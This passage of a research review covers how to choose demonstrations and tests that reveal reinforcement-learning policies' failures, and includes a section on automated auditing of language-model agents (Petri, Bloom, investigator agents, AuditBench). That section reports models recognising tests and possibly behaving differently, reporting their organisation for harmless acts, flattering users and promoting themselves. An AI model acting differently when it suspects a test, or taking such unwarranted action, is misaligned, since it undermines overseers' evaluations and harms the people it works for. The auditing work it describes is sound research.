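Frost and colleagues consider five ways the environment in use may differ from the training environment. The table gives an example of each for a grid with several rooms.

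| Shift | Change | Example | Should the demonstrations help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A new start that is reachable in training | The agent starts in another connected room | Yes, because the explorer can go there |
| B | A new start that is unreachable in training | The agent starts in a room without a door | Probably not, because the explorer can't get in |
| C | A new layout that hardly affects the policy's network | A piece of wall is missing | Yes, if the policy acts as if the wall were still there |
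| D | Actions have different effects everywhere | Every move takes the agent two cells | Probably not, because runs from the same state now differ |
| E | Actions have different effects in a few states | One slippery cell sends the agent into another room | Partly, because a viewer can't predict the slip but can predict what the agent does next |

In shift E, the slip only moves the agent to a new state, and the environment then behaves as it did in training. The demonstrations are useful for the part of the run after the slip.

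The claim about shift C is the most doubtful. A missing piece of wall looks trivial to a person, but the network may react to it strongly. In the earlier *CROP* experiments, policies that saw the whole grid walked into holes once the holes had moved. A tester could check for such a reaction by running the policy with and without the piece of wall, but anyone who can simulate the change could show viewers the policy in the new layout directly.

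### What viewers learned

Frost and colleagues tested only shift A. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used a grid of four connected rooms. Each participant watched ten demonstrations and then answered ten questions. The first group saw random recorded runs from the training start region. The second saw runs from the same region that contained the policy's critical states, defined here as those with the lowest entropy. The third saw runs from cells the explorer had chosen.

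In the first task, participants had to recognise the policy's behaviour. The policy had learned in the top-left room and usually failed when it started in the test room. Participants saw the agent in the test room and chose which of three videos showed what happened next. One video showed the real policy, one a policy that always succeeds, and one a policy that fails in a visibly different way.

In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given state. This task used two policies, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and one that could succeed only from the bottom-right. The questions covered all four rooms.

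| Demonstrations | Recognised the behaviour | Participants | Predicted success or failure | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Exploratory runs | 36.4% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

Guessing would give a score of 33.3 per cent on the first task. The exploratory group did significantly better than the other two in statistical terms, but it scored barely above chance. The other groups scored far below chance, so they can't have been guessing. Ten people guessing at ten questions each would get about 33 of the 100 answers right, while the group that saw random runs got about four.

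These participants had probably watched the agent succeed and so picked the video in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Data on which wrong video people chose would confirm or rule out this explanation, but they don't report it. If this explanation is right, the narrow demonstrations left viewers with a false belief about the agent. The varied ones prevented that error, but most people who watched them still didn't learn how the agent fails.

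An average close to chance could also hide large differences between viewers. If four of the ten people in the exploratory group had understood the policy and scored 85 per cent, while the other six had been misled and scored 4 per cent, the average would be 36.4 per cent. Individual scores would show whether the demonstrations helped some people a lot or everyone a little.

On the second task, the differences were not significant, and all three scores look poor compared with always answering "fail", which would have scored about 75 per cent if the questions were spread evenly over the rooms. The viewers evidently used only part of the information in the exploratory demonstrations. Ten starts drawn uniformly at random have a 78 per cent chance of including every room, and a viewer who noted where the agent succeeded could have answered nearly every question correctly.

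Frost and colleagues suggest that crowd workers have little experience of reinforcement learning and little time to study an agent, and they propose testing developers instead. That would be worthwhile, but the conditions were already favourable because the environment was simple and the explorer was perfect and visited the test room.

The study also doesn't show that critical states are a poor criterion. The critical-state group saw only runs from the training room, so they would not have seen the test room under any criterion. Selecting critical states from the exploratory runs would make the comparison fairer, and Frost and colleagues suggest combining the two methods in future work.

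### Changing one thing in a game

Witty and colleagues moved agents into new states to measure generalisation, but did not show the results to viewers. They used the game Amidar, in which the player earns reward the first time it crosses each line segment of the board and has to avoid five enemies. To produce off-policy states, they forced the agent to take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game, or had it take over games begun by people or by other trained agents.

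To test unreachable states, they built a copy of the game that let them edit the board before play. They removed enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked segments as already crossed, or moved the player's starting position. Each edit changes one feature of the game, so the tester knows what caused any failure. Handing over a game in progress changes the positions of the player, the enemies and the crossed segments all at once.

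Small edits had large effects. In one example, the researchers marked a single segment as crossed, which brings the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, and its reward fell by about a factor of ten. After edits of this kind and after changes to the starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before the agent had crossed any segment.

The edited games were not much harder in themselves. Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each type of edit, and these earned 77 per cent of the normal reward with crossed segments and 90 per cent with new starting positions. The agent trained with fewer enemies earned only 14 per cent, but removing enemies should make the game easier, so its score is a poor measure of that version's difficulty.

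Witty and colleagues also measured the difference between the value an agent predicts for a state and the return it then gets. In the familiar game the errors were small and went in both directions, but in off-policy and unreachable states the predictions were consistently too high. For example, if an agent in the grid predicts a return of 46 but stands still until time runs out and gets −100, the error is 146. If this pattern holds in other environments, choosing critical states from exploratory runs by their values is risky, because the estimates are least accurate in those runs. The entropy test doesn't use value estimates, but a policy can also have low entropy in an unfamiliar state while favouring the wrong action.

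The results also bear on shift C. Witty and colleagues compared activity in the network's last layer with that layer's activity during training. Performance was worst where the activity differed most, as it did for crossed segments and new starting positions. A change that seems minor to a person can therefore produce activity very different from that seen in training, and demonstrations from the original game would not prepare a viewer for how the agent then behaves.

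More varied training improved results. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent, both when continuing games that people had begun and in the edited games. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar link. Its agents trained on 40 start states and were then tested on new ones, some reachable and some with an unfamiliar layout. Agents that acted optimally in more of the reachable states did better in both tests. Exploratory demonstrations may therefore partly indicate how well a policy will handle unreachable states too, but a viewer can't use a correlation across agents to predict what one agent will do in a particular new layout.

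### Generating states to order

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) create new states as images. They record 10,000 frames of the agent's play and train a generative model that compresses each frame into 100 numbers and reconstructs the frame from them. The training penalises visual errors, especially in parts of the screen that influence the agent's action. It also penalises reconstructions that change the agent's output. Another term in the training objective keeps the 100 numbers close to a normal distribution, so that numbers sampled from that distribution also produce plausible frames.

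A search then adjusts the numbers until the frame meets a chosen target. One target is a low value for even the best action, which should produce situations where the agent predicts a poor outcome whatever it does. Another is a large gap between the values of the best and worst actions, which is almost the same as the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. This method generates such states, whereas HIGHLIGHTS can only select them from recordings in which they occur.

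In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames for each action in which the agent would value that action highly. Many frames showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, whatever the action, although only moving up makes sense there. This suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface. They then watched ordinary rollouts and found that it died mainly from lack of air. The flaw was also visible in the 10,000 recorded frames, but it was much easier to notice in a handful of generated ones.

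Rupprecht and colleagues also studied a driving agent trained among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. They generated 16 frames in which the agent expected a low return, and these showed other cars and traffic lights but nobody about to be hit. They suspected that the agent didn't recognise the danger to people, and confirmed this by testing it among distracted pedestrians, some of whom it ran over.

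The rollouts among distracted pedestrians confirmed the suspicion, but the generated frames were weak evidence for it. If the generative model learned from recordings in which people almost never stepped in front of the car, it might be unable to generate such a scene even for an agent that treated it as dangerous.

Generated frames can also be inaccurate. Rupprecht and colleagues tested this by letting agents play from redrawn frames instead of real ones. In Pong the agent scored 14 with both, but in Q*bert the score fell from 64 to 31. An odd reaction to a generated frame may therefore result from inaccuracies in the frame.

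Rupprecht and colleagues also show that the generated frames are new, since 73 per cent differed from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. A new frame can still show something impossible, so Frost and colleagues prefer to reach states through valid actions. A generated frame also has no underlying game state, so the agent can't continue from it and the viewer sees a single choice without its consequences. The method is best for suggesting what to test in a simulator. Rupprecht and colleagues report no study of whether viewers learn from the frames.

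### Scenarios for language-model agents

A language model that acts as an agent is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, including instructions and the output of any tools, and its action is the next message or tool call. Developers often train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The models could have too many different conversations to list, so researchers use other language models to set up varied situations.

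One tool for this is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). A researcher writes a seed instruction that outlines a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the tools and their output, while the target model being studied responds. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 scales, and the researcher reads the most interesting ones. For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds with each of five auditors, producing 555 transcripts per target. Models sometimes reported their organisation for harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the ocean.

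The auditor can intervene at the same points as a tester in the grid. It sets the start state by writing the opening instructions and controls the environment by simulating the user and the tools. It can also roll the conversation back and try another message, much as a simulator restarts from a saved state.

Finally, the auditor can write the beginning of the target's reply, which overrides the target's policy as the explorer does in the grid. Witty and colleagues' definition counts the resulting conversation as reachable, since some policy could have written those words. The same is true of any text the target could produce, so the definition excludes too little. A more practical test is whether real users, real tools and the target itself would ever produce such a conversation.

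Auditors often fail to make their scenarios realistic. Anthropic gives the example of messages dated 2024, which a newer model could recognise as older than its training data. It also found that the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in auditors' messages as in human ones. A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas the agent in the grid makes the same move in a given cell however it got there.

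Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a check that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and it also made the seeds more realistic. With both changes, signs that the model had recognised a test fell by a median of 47 per cent among Claude models. However, opportunities to misbehave now appeared later and among more routine material. Some targets seem to have missed them, so those transcripts showed less about how the model would respond.

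Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has since transferred Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, the latest version has an add-on that runs the target with its actual instructions and surrounding software. This makes the start state more like those in real use, but the auditor still has to invent what happens next.

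Choosing the seeds raises the same problem as the uniform prior, except that there is no list of states to be uniform over. Suppose a model flatters the user in half of the scenarios that invite flattery. If 10 of 100 seeds invite it, the model flatters in 5 per cent of transcripts. If 40 do, it flatters in 20 per cent. Anthropic calls the mix of seeds largely arbitrary and advises using the scores only to compare models.

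*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring one behaviour at a time. A model generates scenarios that might bring out the behaviour from a description of it, then runs them with the target, and a judge scores the results from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of runs that score at least 7. A diversity setting controls how many of the scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each, so it covers far fewer kinds of situation than its size suggests.

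Gupta and colleagues tried to validate Bloom by using instructions to give models ten artificial quirks and comparing these models with ordinary ones. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

The result depended heavily on which model ran the conversation. One quirk made the target increasingly enthusiastic over the conversation. When GPT-5 ran it, the quirky model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points when other models did. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that what an auditor brings out can depend on the context it receives. A low score may therefore mean that the behaviour is rare or that the auditor was bad at finding it. Frost and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with their perfect explorer, but language-model researchers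 have no equivalent.

Other researchers train the explorer. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models that write prompts to elicit a chosen behaviour, such as making up facts. Each round of training favours prompts unlike those from earlier rounds, for the same reason that REACT gives no credit for copies. The prompts led the target model to make up facts 85 per cent of the time. This shows that many different prompts can trigger the behaviour, but not how often ordinary users trigger it. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, trains agents to write realistic prompts and uses them to calculate a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page.

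Adaptive auditors also make models hard to compare, because each target gets a different conversation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem in a test for unwanted traits outside the training domain. The researchers told the auditor what the model had trained on and asked it to bring out the trait elsewhere. They kept the 50 prompts per model that had led to the most concerning replies, pooled them, and ran every model on the whole pool.

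Scenario generation can produce far more demonstrations than anyone will read, so some must again be selected. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of finding hidden behaviours, ran 106 Petri seeds three times on each model. From the roughly 318 transcripts, it kept the 50 that a judge rated most concerning and bizarre, about a sixth of the total, and gave these to an AI agent that had to work out from them what the model was like.

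## Coverage, representativeness and what viewers infer

Coverage is the share of possible situations or behaviours that a summary includes. Representativeness is how well the summary reflects what the policy does, and how often, in the situations that matter to the viewer. Improving either can worsen the other. The transcripts that *AuditBench* selected may include every kind of misbehaviour the model displayed, but viewers can't tell from them how often it misbehaves.

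### Ten cells out of 81

Suppose a policy in the grid falls into a hole from 5 of the 81 start cells and reaches the target from the other 76. A viewer watches ten runs from different cells drawn at random. The viewer sees no fall if all five failing cells are among the 71 that the summary leaves out, and the chance of that is

(71 × 70 × 69 × 68 × 67) / (81 × 80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 0.51

About half of such summaries therefore contain no falls, which suggests that the policy never fails. Another 38 per cent contain one fall, which suggests a failure rate of 10 per cent, and the remaining 11 per cent contain two or more. The average over many draws matches the true rate of 5/81, or 6 per cent. But no single set of ten runs can show a rate of 6 per cent, so each viewer gets a wrong figure even when the draw is fair.

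Suppose a search for diverse behaviour returns ten runs, four of which end in a hole. These runs include 80 per cent of the failing cells, while a random draw includes 12 per cent on average. A viewer who takes the diverse set as typical will estimate the failure rate at 40 per cent, more than six times the true rate.

Coverage also depends on what one counts. Both summaries include ten of the 81 start cells, so they cover start cells equally. However, the diverse set includes both outcomes, while a random set without a fall includes only one. REACT's fidelity measure doesn't settle this, because it depends only on the runs in the set, not on how common they are.

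### Putting the frequencies back

The simplest remedy is to label each behaviour with how often it occurs, such as "the policy falls from 5 of the 81 start cells". In the grid, a computer can get this count by running the policy from every start cell. In larger environments, it can estimate the rate from a few hundred runs with random starts, which nobody needs to watch. If the true rate is 6 per cent, an estimate from 300 runs will usually be within three percentage points of it. If none of the 300 runs ends in a fall, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent.

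A program can count how often a behaviour occurs only if it has a definition it can apply. REACT's search doesn't need one, so it can run first. The search finds an odd run, a person defines what is odd about it, and a program counts how often that happens from random starts.

Another option is to weight each demonstration by the number of cells it stands for. In the diverse set, four falls stand for five cells, so each has a weight of 1.25. Six successes stand for 76 cells, so each has a weight of about 12.7. The weighted failure rate is (4 × 1.25) / 81, which is 6 per cent again. This works well for calculations, but a person watching ten clips will probably struggle to treat one as ten times as important as another.

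A summary can also show a typical set beside an unusual one, for example five runs from random cells and five from the search, each under its own heading. The typical set has a 72 per cent chance of containing no fall, which gives roughly the right impression of a policy that rarely falls. The unusual set shows what a fall looks like. Sequeira and Gervasio's results with mixed Frogger summaries support this, but viewers have only half their time for each set.

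### Representative of what

The policy's failure rate is 6 per cent if every start cell is equally likely. Other distributions over start cells are just as reasonable, and the policy has a different failure rate under each.

| Reference | Start cells | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | Always the training cell | 0% |
| All reachable starts | Each of the 81 cells equally often | 6% |
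| Expected use | Half the runs from the training cell, half spread evenly over a row of nine cells, three of which fail | 17% |

A summary of typical training behavior would contain no falls. It would be accurate for someone who will use the policy exactly as its developers trained it, but misleading for everyone else. Owners normally care about how the policy will be used, which they have to forecast. Frost and colleagues avoided this forecast by treating all reachable starting states as equally likely.

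The sampling unit also matters. If a fall takes three steps and a success takes 14, the five falls account for 15 of the 1,079 steps in all 81 runs, or 1.4 per cent. A clip drawn at random from recorded play is therefore much less likely to show a failure than a run drawn at random. The random clips in the Pac-Man study were drawn this way, so they were representative of the agent's time rather than its games.

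In *RoCUS*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) argue that testers neglect how likely a situation is. They imagine a self-driving car that swerves badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. This finding is of little use if the car will drive only in New York City, where a tester would learn more from a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards the car.

### Sampling for a stated behaviour

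Bayes' rule offers a way to look for a particular behaviour without losing track of how likely each situation is:

p(situation | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | situation) × p(situation)

The last term is the prior, the probability of meeting the situation. The term before it is the likelihood, which measures how strongly the situation brings out the behaviour. The result is the posterior, from which the method draws its demonstrations. Suppose the likelihood of swerving is 0.01 on a clear road, 0.5 when a pedestrian steps out and 1 when a farm animal does. The table applies the rule to two places with invented priors.

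| Situation | City: prior | City: share of demonstrations | Country: prior | Country: share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 90% | 15% | 95% | 17% |
| Pedestrian | 9.9% | 83% | 1% | 9% |
| Farm animal | 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 73% |

The car is the same in both places, but a city tester would mostly see pedestrians and a country tester mostly animals. A method that looked only for the worst swerve would show both testers the farm animal. The prior makes the choice of reference explicit, and anyone who disagrees with that choice can use a different prior.

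*Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to image classifiers. The user chooses a target confidence, such as 50 per cent for each of two classes, and the method samples images for which the classifier has that confidence. Because a sampler would hardly ever find an exact match, the method also accepts near misses, giving them less weight the further their confidence is from the target.

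The standard alternative is to search a test set. Among 10,000 handwritten digits, Booth and colleagues found only 12 images that the classifier rated about equally likely to be either of two digits. These covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs, while their sampler covered 38. They also checked 84 digits that the classifier had apparently misclassified with high confidence, and judged that in 60 cases the classifier was right and the label was wrong.

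The sampler found the ambiguous digits when its prior was a generative model that tends to produce blurry images, but rarely found any when the prior was a model that produces sharper, more realistic ones. To rule out a fault in the sampler, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain between neighbouring digits, and the sampler then found ambiguous examples for all ten pairs they tried. They concluded that the ordinary classifier is rarely uncertain about realistic digits. A user who had seen only the blurry examples could easily have inferred that it often is.

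They also warn that a system can have defects even when no bad examples are found, and that users may then trust it too much. In the grid, a sampler whose prior leaves out the five failing cells will never show a fall, however long it runs.

### How RoCUS works

RoCUS extends the method from single images to whole trajectories. A task is one complete situation, such as a layout of obstacles, and a number b measures the behaviour of interest on each run, such as jerkiness or distance from the nearest obstacle. To find runs in which b is close to a target, the procedure is as follows:

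1. Run the policy on tasks drawn from the prior and record b for each.
2. Choose a share α, say 5 per cent, and set a tolerance σ so that this share of the ordinary runs lies within √3 × σ of the target.
3. Pick a random task, run the policy, and multiply the task's prior probability by a weight for how close b is to the target. The weight follows a normal curve of width σ.
4. Change the task a little, run the policy again and compute the new score.
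5. Move to the new task if its score is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
6. Record the current task, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 4.

Step 5 assumes that a change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, and the full method corrects for cases where they aren't. In the city example, a clear road scores 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a pedestrian scores 0.099 × 0.5 = 0.0495. The sampler therefore always accepts a proposed change from a clear road to a pedestrian, but accepts the reverse change 18 per cent of the time. In the long run, it records each situation in proportion to its score, which gives the shares in the table.

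When the user wants as much of a behaviour as possible, there is no fixed target. RoCUS then measures b in standard deviations above its average, converts this to a score between 0 and 1, and sets the target at 1. A run two standard deviations above the average scores 0.88, and a run three above scores 0.95. Because the most extreme runs score only slightly higher than strong ones, the sampler is less likely to get stuck on a single outlier.

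The obvious alternative to RoCUS is to run the policy on N random tasks and show the k most extreme runs. Zhou and colleagues found that as N grew relative to k, the examples became more extreme but less varied. With a small N, the farm animal might not appear at all, and with a very large N it would appear in every example. The user of RoCUS instead chooses α. An α of 5 per cent means that the demonstrations represent roughly the 5 per cent of ordinary runs nearest the target. This tells the viewer something about how often a behaviour occurs, whereas the samples alone show only where it occurs.

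### What RoCUS found

Zhou and colleagues tried RoCUS on a robot that had to travel from the lower left corner of an area to the upper right, around irregular obstacles. They compared a neural network trained to imitate example paths with two conventional controllers: a planner that explores random routes and a formula that bends the robot's course around obstacles.

The researchers asked for runs that stayed as close as possible to the straight line between the corners. The runs of both conventional controllers were roughly symmetrical around that line. The neural network mostly kept to the left of it, even when the researchers restarted the sampler many times. Nothing in the task or the network favours the left, so they attribute this to chance in the training data or the training itself. The network also passed very close to obstacles, because the paths it had learned from did too. A high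 success rate would not have revealed either tendency, and the second could cause a collision if a real robot's steering were slightly inaccurate.

Their other test used a robot arm with seven joints that had to reach under a divider on a table. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could reach targets on both sides with little movement. The formula-based controller failed often, so the researchers sampled the targets where the arm came closest to succeeding, all of which were on the left. The arm's body was getting caught on the divider when it reached to the right, so they made the controller stay farther from the divider. New samples then appeared on both sides, and performance improved greatly.

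Zhou and colleagues plot the sampled runs over ordinary runs in a different colour, which is another way to show an unusual set beside a typical one. But the researchers interpreted the samples themselves, and they know how such controllers work. It is less clear what an ordinary user would conclude. The user also has to name a behaviour in advance, so someone who doesn't think of left and right wouldn't search directly for a difference between them. Zhou and colleagues found this asymmetry while searching for something else.

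### Viewers who infer a goal

Viewers go beyond the runs they have watched, so a summary can have accurate frequencies and still lead them to wrong predictions. Some researchers therefore judge a summary by how well a viewer could reconstruct the policy from it. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* states the task as choosing a set T of k states and actions to maximise

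ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

Here π* is the real policy, M is a model of how the viewer generalises, and π̂(T, M) is the policy the viewer would infer from T according to M. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are, for example by the share of unseen states in which they choose the same action. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues explain in *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies* that one would ideally ask viewers what they currently think the policy is, then pick the next demonstration to correct their mistakes. Asking a person at every step is impractical, so M takes the person's place.

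*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) assumes that viewers infer what the agent is trying to achieve and predict its actions from that. Its example is a simulated car whose reward is a weighted sum of features such as closeness to other cars, acceleration and turning. The viewer begins with many possible sets of weights and discards those that don't fit the car's behaviour. On an empty road a cautious car and a pushy one drive alike, so the viewer learns nothing. If the car speeds up to merge in front of another, the viewer can rule out the cautious weights.

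A perfect reasoner could discard every set of weights whose best path differs at all from the one shown, and a single example was enough for that viewer. People can't make such fine distinctions. Suppose the candidate sets of weights produce a cautious, a balanced and a pushy car, and the car shown is the pushy one. In one scene, its path is on average half a metre from the balanced path and six metres from the cautious one. A viewer who notices only differences above one metre can rule out just the cautious car, which raises the probability of the right answer from 1/3 to 1/2. In another scene, both alternatives are more than four metres away, so the viewer can rule out both and the probability rises to 1. A method designed for perfect viewers would not favour the second scene, because they could identify the car from either.

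Huang and colleagues tested several models of this imprecision. Each algorithm chose up to ten examples from 21,216 highway scenes, one at a time, each time adding the scene that most increased the viewer's estimated probability of the right weights. Participants watched the examples and then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new scenes. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, and gained that many points if they were right or lost that many if they were wrong.

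The study had 161 participants after exclusions. The best model assumed that viewers overlook small differences in the car's position. It led to better predictions than the model of a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than randomly chosen scenes. The number of examples had almost no relation to performance.

In each kind of scene the car had two strategies, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. People who had seen only one strategy did worse on the other than people who had seen neither. The first group seems to have assumed that the car always did what they had seen, an error that Frost and colleagues also noticed among their viewers. An incomplete set of examples can therefore be worse than none, which is a strong argument for covering the range of strategies.

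Huang and colleagues then added a bonus for each strategy that the examples included. This version did better than random scenes (p = 0.049), though they note that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Random scenes that covered all eight strategies were not significantly better than ordinary random ones. The evidence slightly favours combining coverage with a model of the viewer, but it is too weak to show that either is necessary.

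### Viewers who copy actions

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* also makes summaries for viewers who copy what the agent did in similar states. The two selection methods use different criteria.

For viewers who infer a goal, the method looks for trajectories that narrow down the possible rewards. Suppose an agent dislikes mud, and the viewer wants to know how many extra steps the agent would take to avoid one muddy cell. If the agent takes a mud-free nine-step path instead of a five-step path through two muddy cells, avoiding one cell must be worth more than two steps. If it crosses one muddy cell in another run to save six steps, avoiding the cell must be worth less than six. A third run in which it crosses one muddy cell to save eight steps adds nothing, so the method leaves it out.

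For viewers who copy the actions they have seen, the method repeatedly adds whichever state would correct the largest number of wrong predictions about other states. For example, a policy might move right in cells 1 to 6 of a row and down in cells 7 to 9. A viewer who sees only "right" in cell 4 will predict "right" everywhere and be wrong about the last three cells. If the viewer also sees "down" in cell 9 and copies whichever shown cell is nearer, every prediction is correct. The actual model bases each prediction on several similar states, not only the nearest.

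The researchers recruited 147 people and used two environments, a grid of coloured tiles and a simulator of HIV treatment with six blood measurements and four combinations of drugs. Each person saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with that of simulated viewers on the same nine questions.

| Environment and summary | Simulated viewer who copies | Simulated viewer who infers a goal | People |
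|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, made for copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, made for inferring a goal | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid, made for copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid, made for inferring a goal | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, 78 per cent of participants described some form of copying, and only one person described inferring a goal. Participants who saw the summary made for copying made significantly better predictions. Those who saw the other summary scored 33 per cent, the same as simulated people who copy from the wrong kind of summary. Guessing would be expected to score 25 per cent, not far below that.

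In the grid, 27 per cent of viewers described inferring a goal and 15 per cent described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no difference, even among viewers who inferred a goal. These viewers did better than those who copied, with 66 per cent correct against 27 per cent, but they chose their own approach and may have understood the task better.

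Assuming the wrong viewer may lower accuracy less than these figures suggest, because the researchers picked summaries and questions that preserved the gap between matched and mismatched viewers. On the nine questions, the simulated copier scored 34 points lower with the other summary than with the one made for copying. Across all the HIV states outside the summary, it scored 13 points lower, 76 per cent compared with 89 per cent.

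In an earlier set of simulations, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*) found that some summaries hold up better than others when the assumption about how viewers think is wrong. This was true for Pac-Man and the HIV simulator but not for the grid. Someone who doesn't know which assumption is right could therefore choose the summary with the best worst-case result. Over all the HIV states, the summary made for viewers who copy does worst when the viewer infers a goal instead, at 44 per cent. The other summary's worst result is 76 per cent, so it would be the safer choice, even though most people in the HIV task turned out to copy.

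People also differ from both models in what they pay attention to. Some participants compared the shapes of the bar charts of blood measurements, and some thought the agent in the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colour mattered. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) continues this line of work by treating the choice of demonstrations as a problem of updating the viewer's beliefs, but a more refined way of updating beliefs won't help much if the viewer is looking at the wrong features.

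### Graphs and written summaries

A description can direct the viewer's attention and state how far a pattern extends, which clips alone can't do. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise teams in which each agent has its own policy and observes only its surroundings. Their summary is a graph in which each node is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow means one task came before another. If robot 1 puts out a fire, robot 2 clears a path, and the two then rescue a victim together, arrows run from the fire and the path to the rescue. No arrow connects the fire and the path, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

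In the first study, 20 people used both this method and an existing one that draws a separate graph for each agent. The new display listed the order of tasks and which agents did them, and showed the three most frequent plans from 100 simulated episodes with the likelihood of each. Participants answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new display, significantly more than the 3.1 with the existing method. They also rated the new display as more complete, but their other ratings, including how well they understood it, were not significantly better.

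The likelihoods show how often each plan occurs, which diverse summaries are criticised for hiding, but a list of the top three plans covers few episodes if behaviour varies a lot. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different graphs, so three of them would represent only 3 per cent of the episodes, and none would be more typical than the rest. Boggess and colleagues point out that their graph for this setting has eight nodes, while the existing method needs 534. However, those 534 nodes cover all 100 episodes, and 100 of the smaller graphs would have about 800 nodes in total.

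The questions in this study were about who does which task, who is most likely to do it, and whether one task must come before another. Participants could find many of the answers in the display, so the result mainly shows that the display is easier to read. A second study, with 21 people, is closer to a test of generalisation. Participants read explanations and predicted whether the robots would complete a task or what they would do next. The new explanations distinguished conditions that must hold from those that may need to hold, while the older ones mentioned only definite conditions and treated each robot separately. People made significantly better predictions with the new explanations on all three types of question and didn't take longer to answer.

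This suggests that readers can use a statement of uncertainty. It doesn't show that words are better than recordings, because the new explanations also added information about teamwork, and nobody in either study watched recordings of the robots.

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) check written explanations by turning them into a policy. Their method converts each number in the agent's records to a level such as "low" or "high", groups similar states, and looks for levels that the common states in a group share. It then produces a sentence for each action, such as "speed is low and distance is high". They write the sentences with a fixed template because the three language models they tried left out some of the information. A program can then follow the sentences as rules, so they can measure how often the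 rules choose the same action as the policy and how well they perform in the environment.

Other measures count the conditions in an explanation, the conditions that appear under more than one action, and the recorded states that no condition covers. The last count measures coverage, but it weights states by how often they occur. Suppose a group contains 100 records of four states, which occur 60, 31, 5 and 4 times, and the method keeps the most common states until they account for 90 per cent of the records. It keeps only two of the four states, but the measured coverage is 91 per cent. If the nine missing records are of states beside a hole, the explanation leaves out the moments a tester most wants to know about.

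Terra and colleagues consider evaluation with people difficult and prone to bias, which is a reason to use automatic measures. But a rule that a program applies perfectly may still confuse readers or lead them to rely on it in states it was never meant to cover. Terra and colleagues cite research in which people preferred text to graphics, and research in which text led people to rely too much on AI.

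None of these studies isolates the effect of adding a description to a few demonstrations. Huber and colleagues didn't test this either, because their heat maps don't show how widely a pattern holds. A direct test would show one group ten clips from the grid, a second group the same clips with the line "falls from 5 of 81 start cells", and a third group a written rule identifying those cells. Each group would then predict the outcome from cells it had not seen. The frequency line should correct viewers' estimates of the overall failure rate, but they could learn which cells to avoid only from the rule.

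## What is gained and lost by ignoring the training reward

REACT selects demonstrations without using the reward, whereas HIGHLIGHTS relies on it through the agent's value estimates. The case for leaving the reward out rests on four claims:

- A high return in training is weak evidence about other situations.
- Two runs can earn the same return through different behaviour.
- An agent's value estimates may be least accurate where the agent performs worst.
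- A misspecified reward gives high scores to behaviour that its designers don't want, so neither returns nor values will draw attention to that behaviour.

The conclusion is that one should choose demonstrations by what the agent does and ignore how much reward it earns. Most of the claims behind it have good evidence, but they support only the weaker conclusion that reward should not be the only criterion.

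In the grid with holes, the training return was misleading, but the reward showed the policy's failures when the policy started from other cells. This is a reason to test a policy in new situations, and it doesn't count against using the reward to judge how the policy performs in them.

A more serious problem is that policies with equal returns can behave differently. Suppose one policy passes right beside a hole and another stays two cells away from it, and both reach the target in 14 steps with a return of 36. Only the first risks falling in if the floor becomes slippery. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that different optimal policies for the same objective typically visit different states or take different actions.

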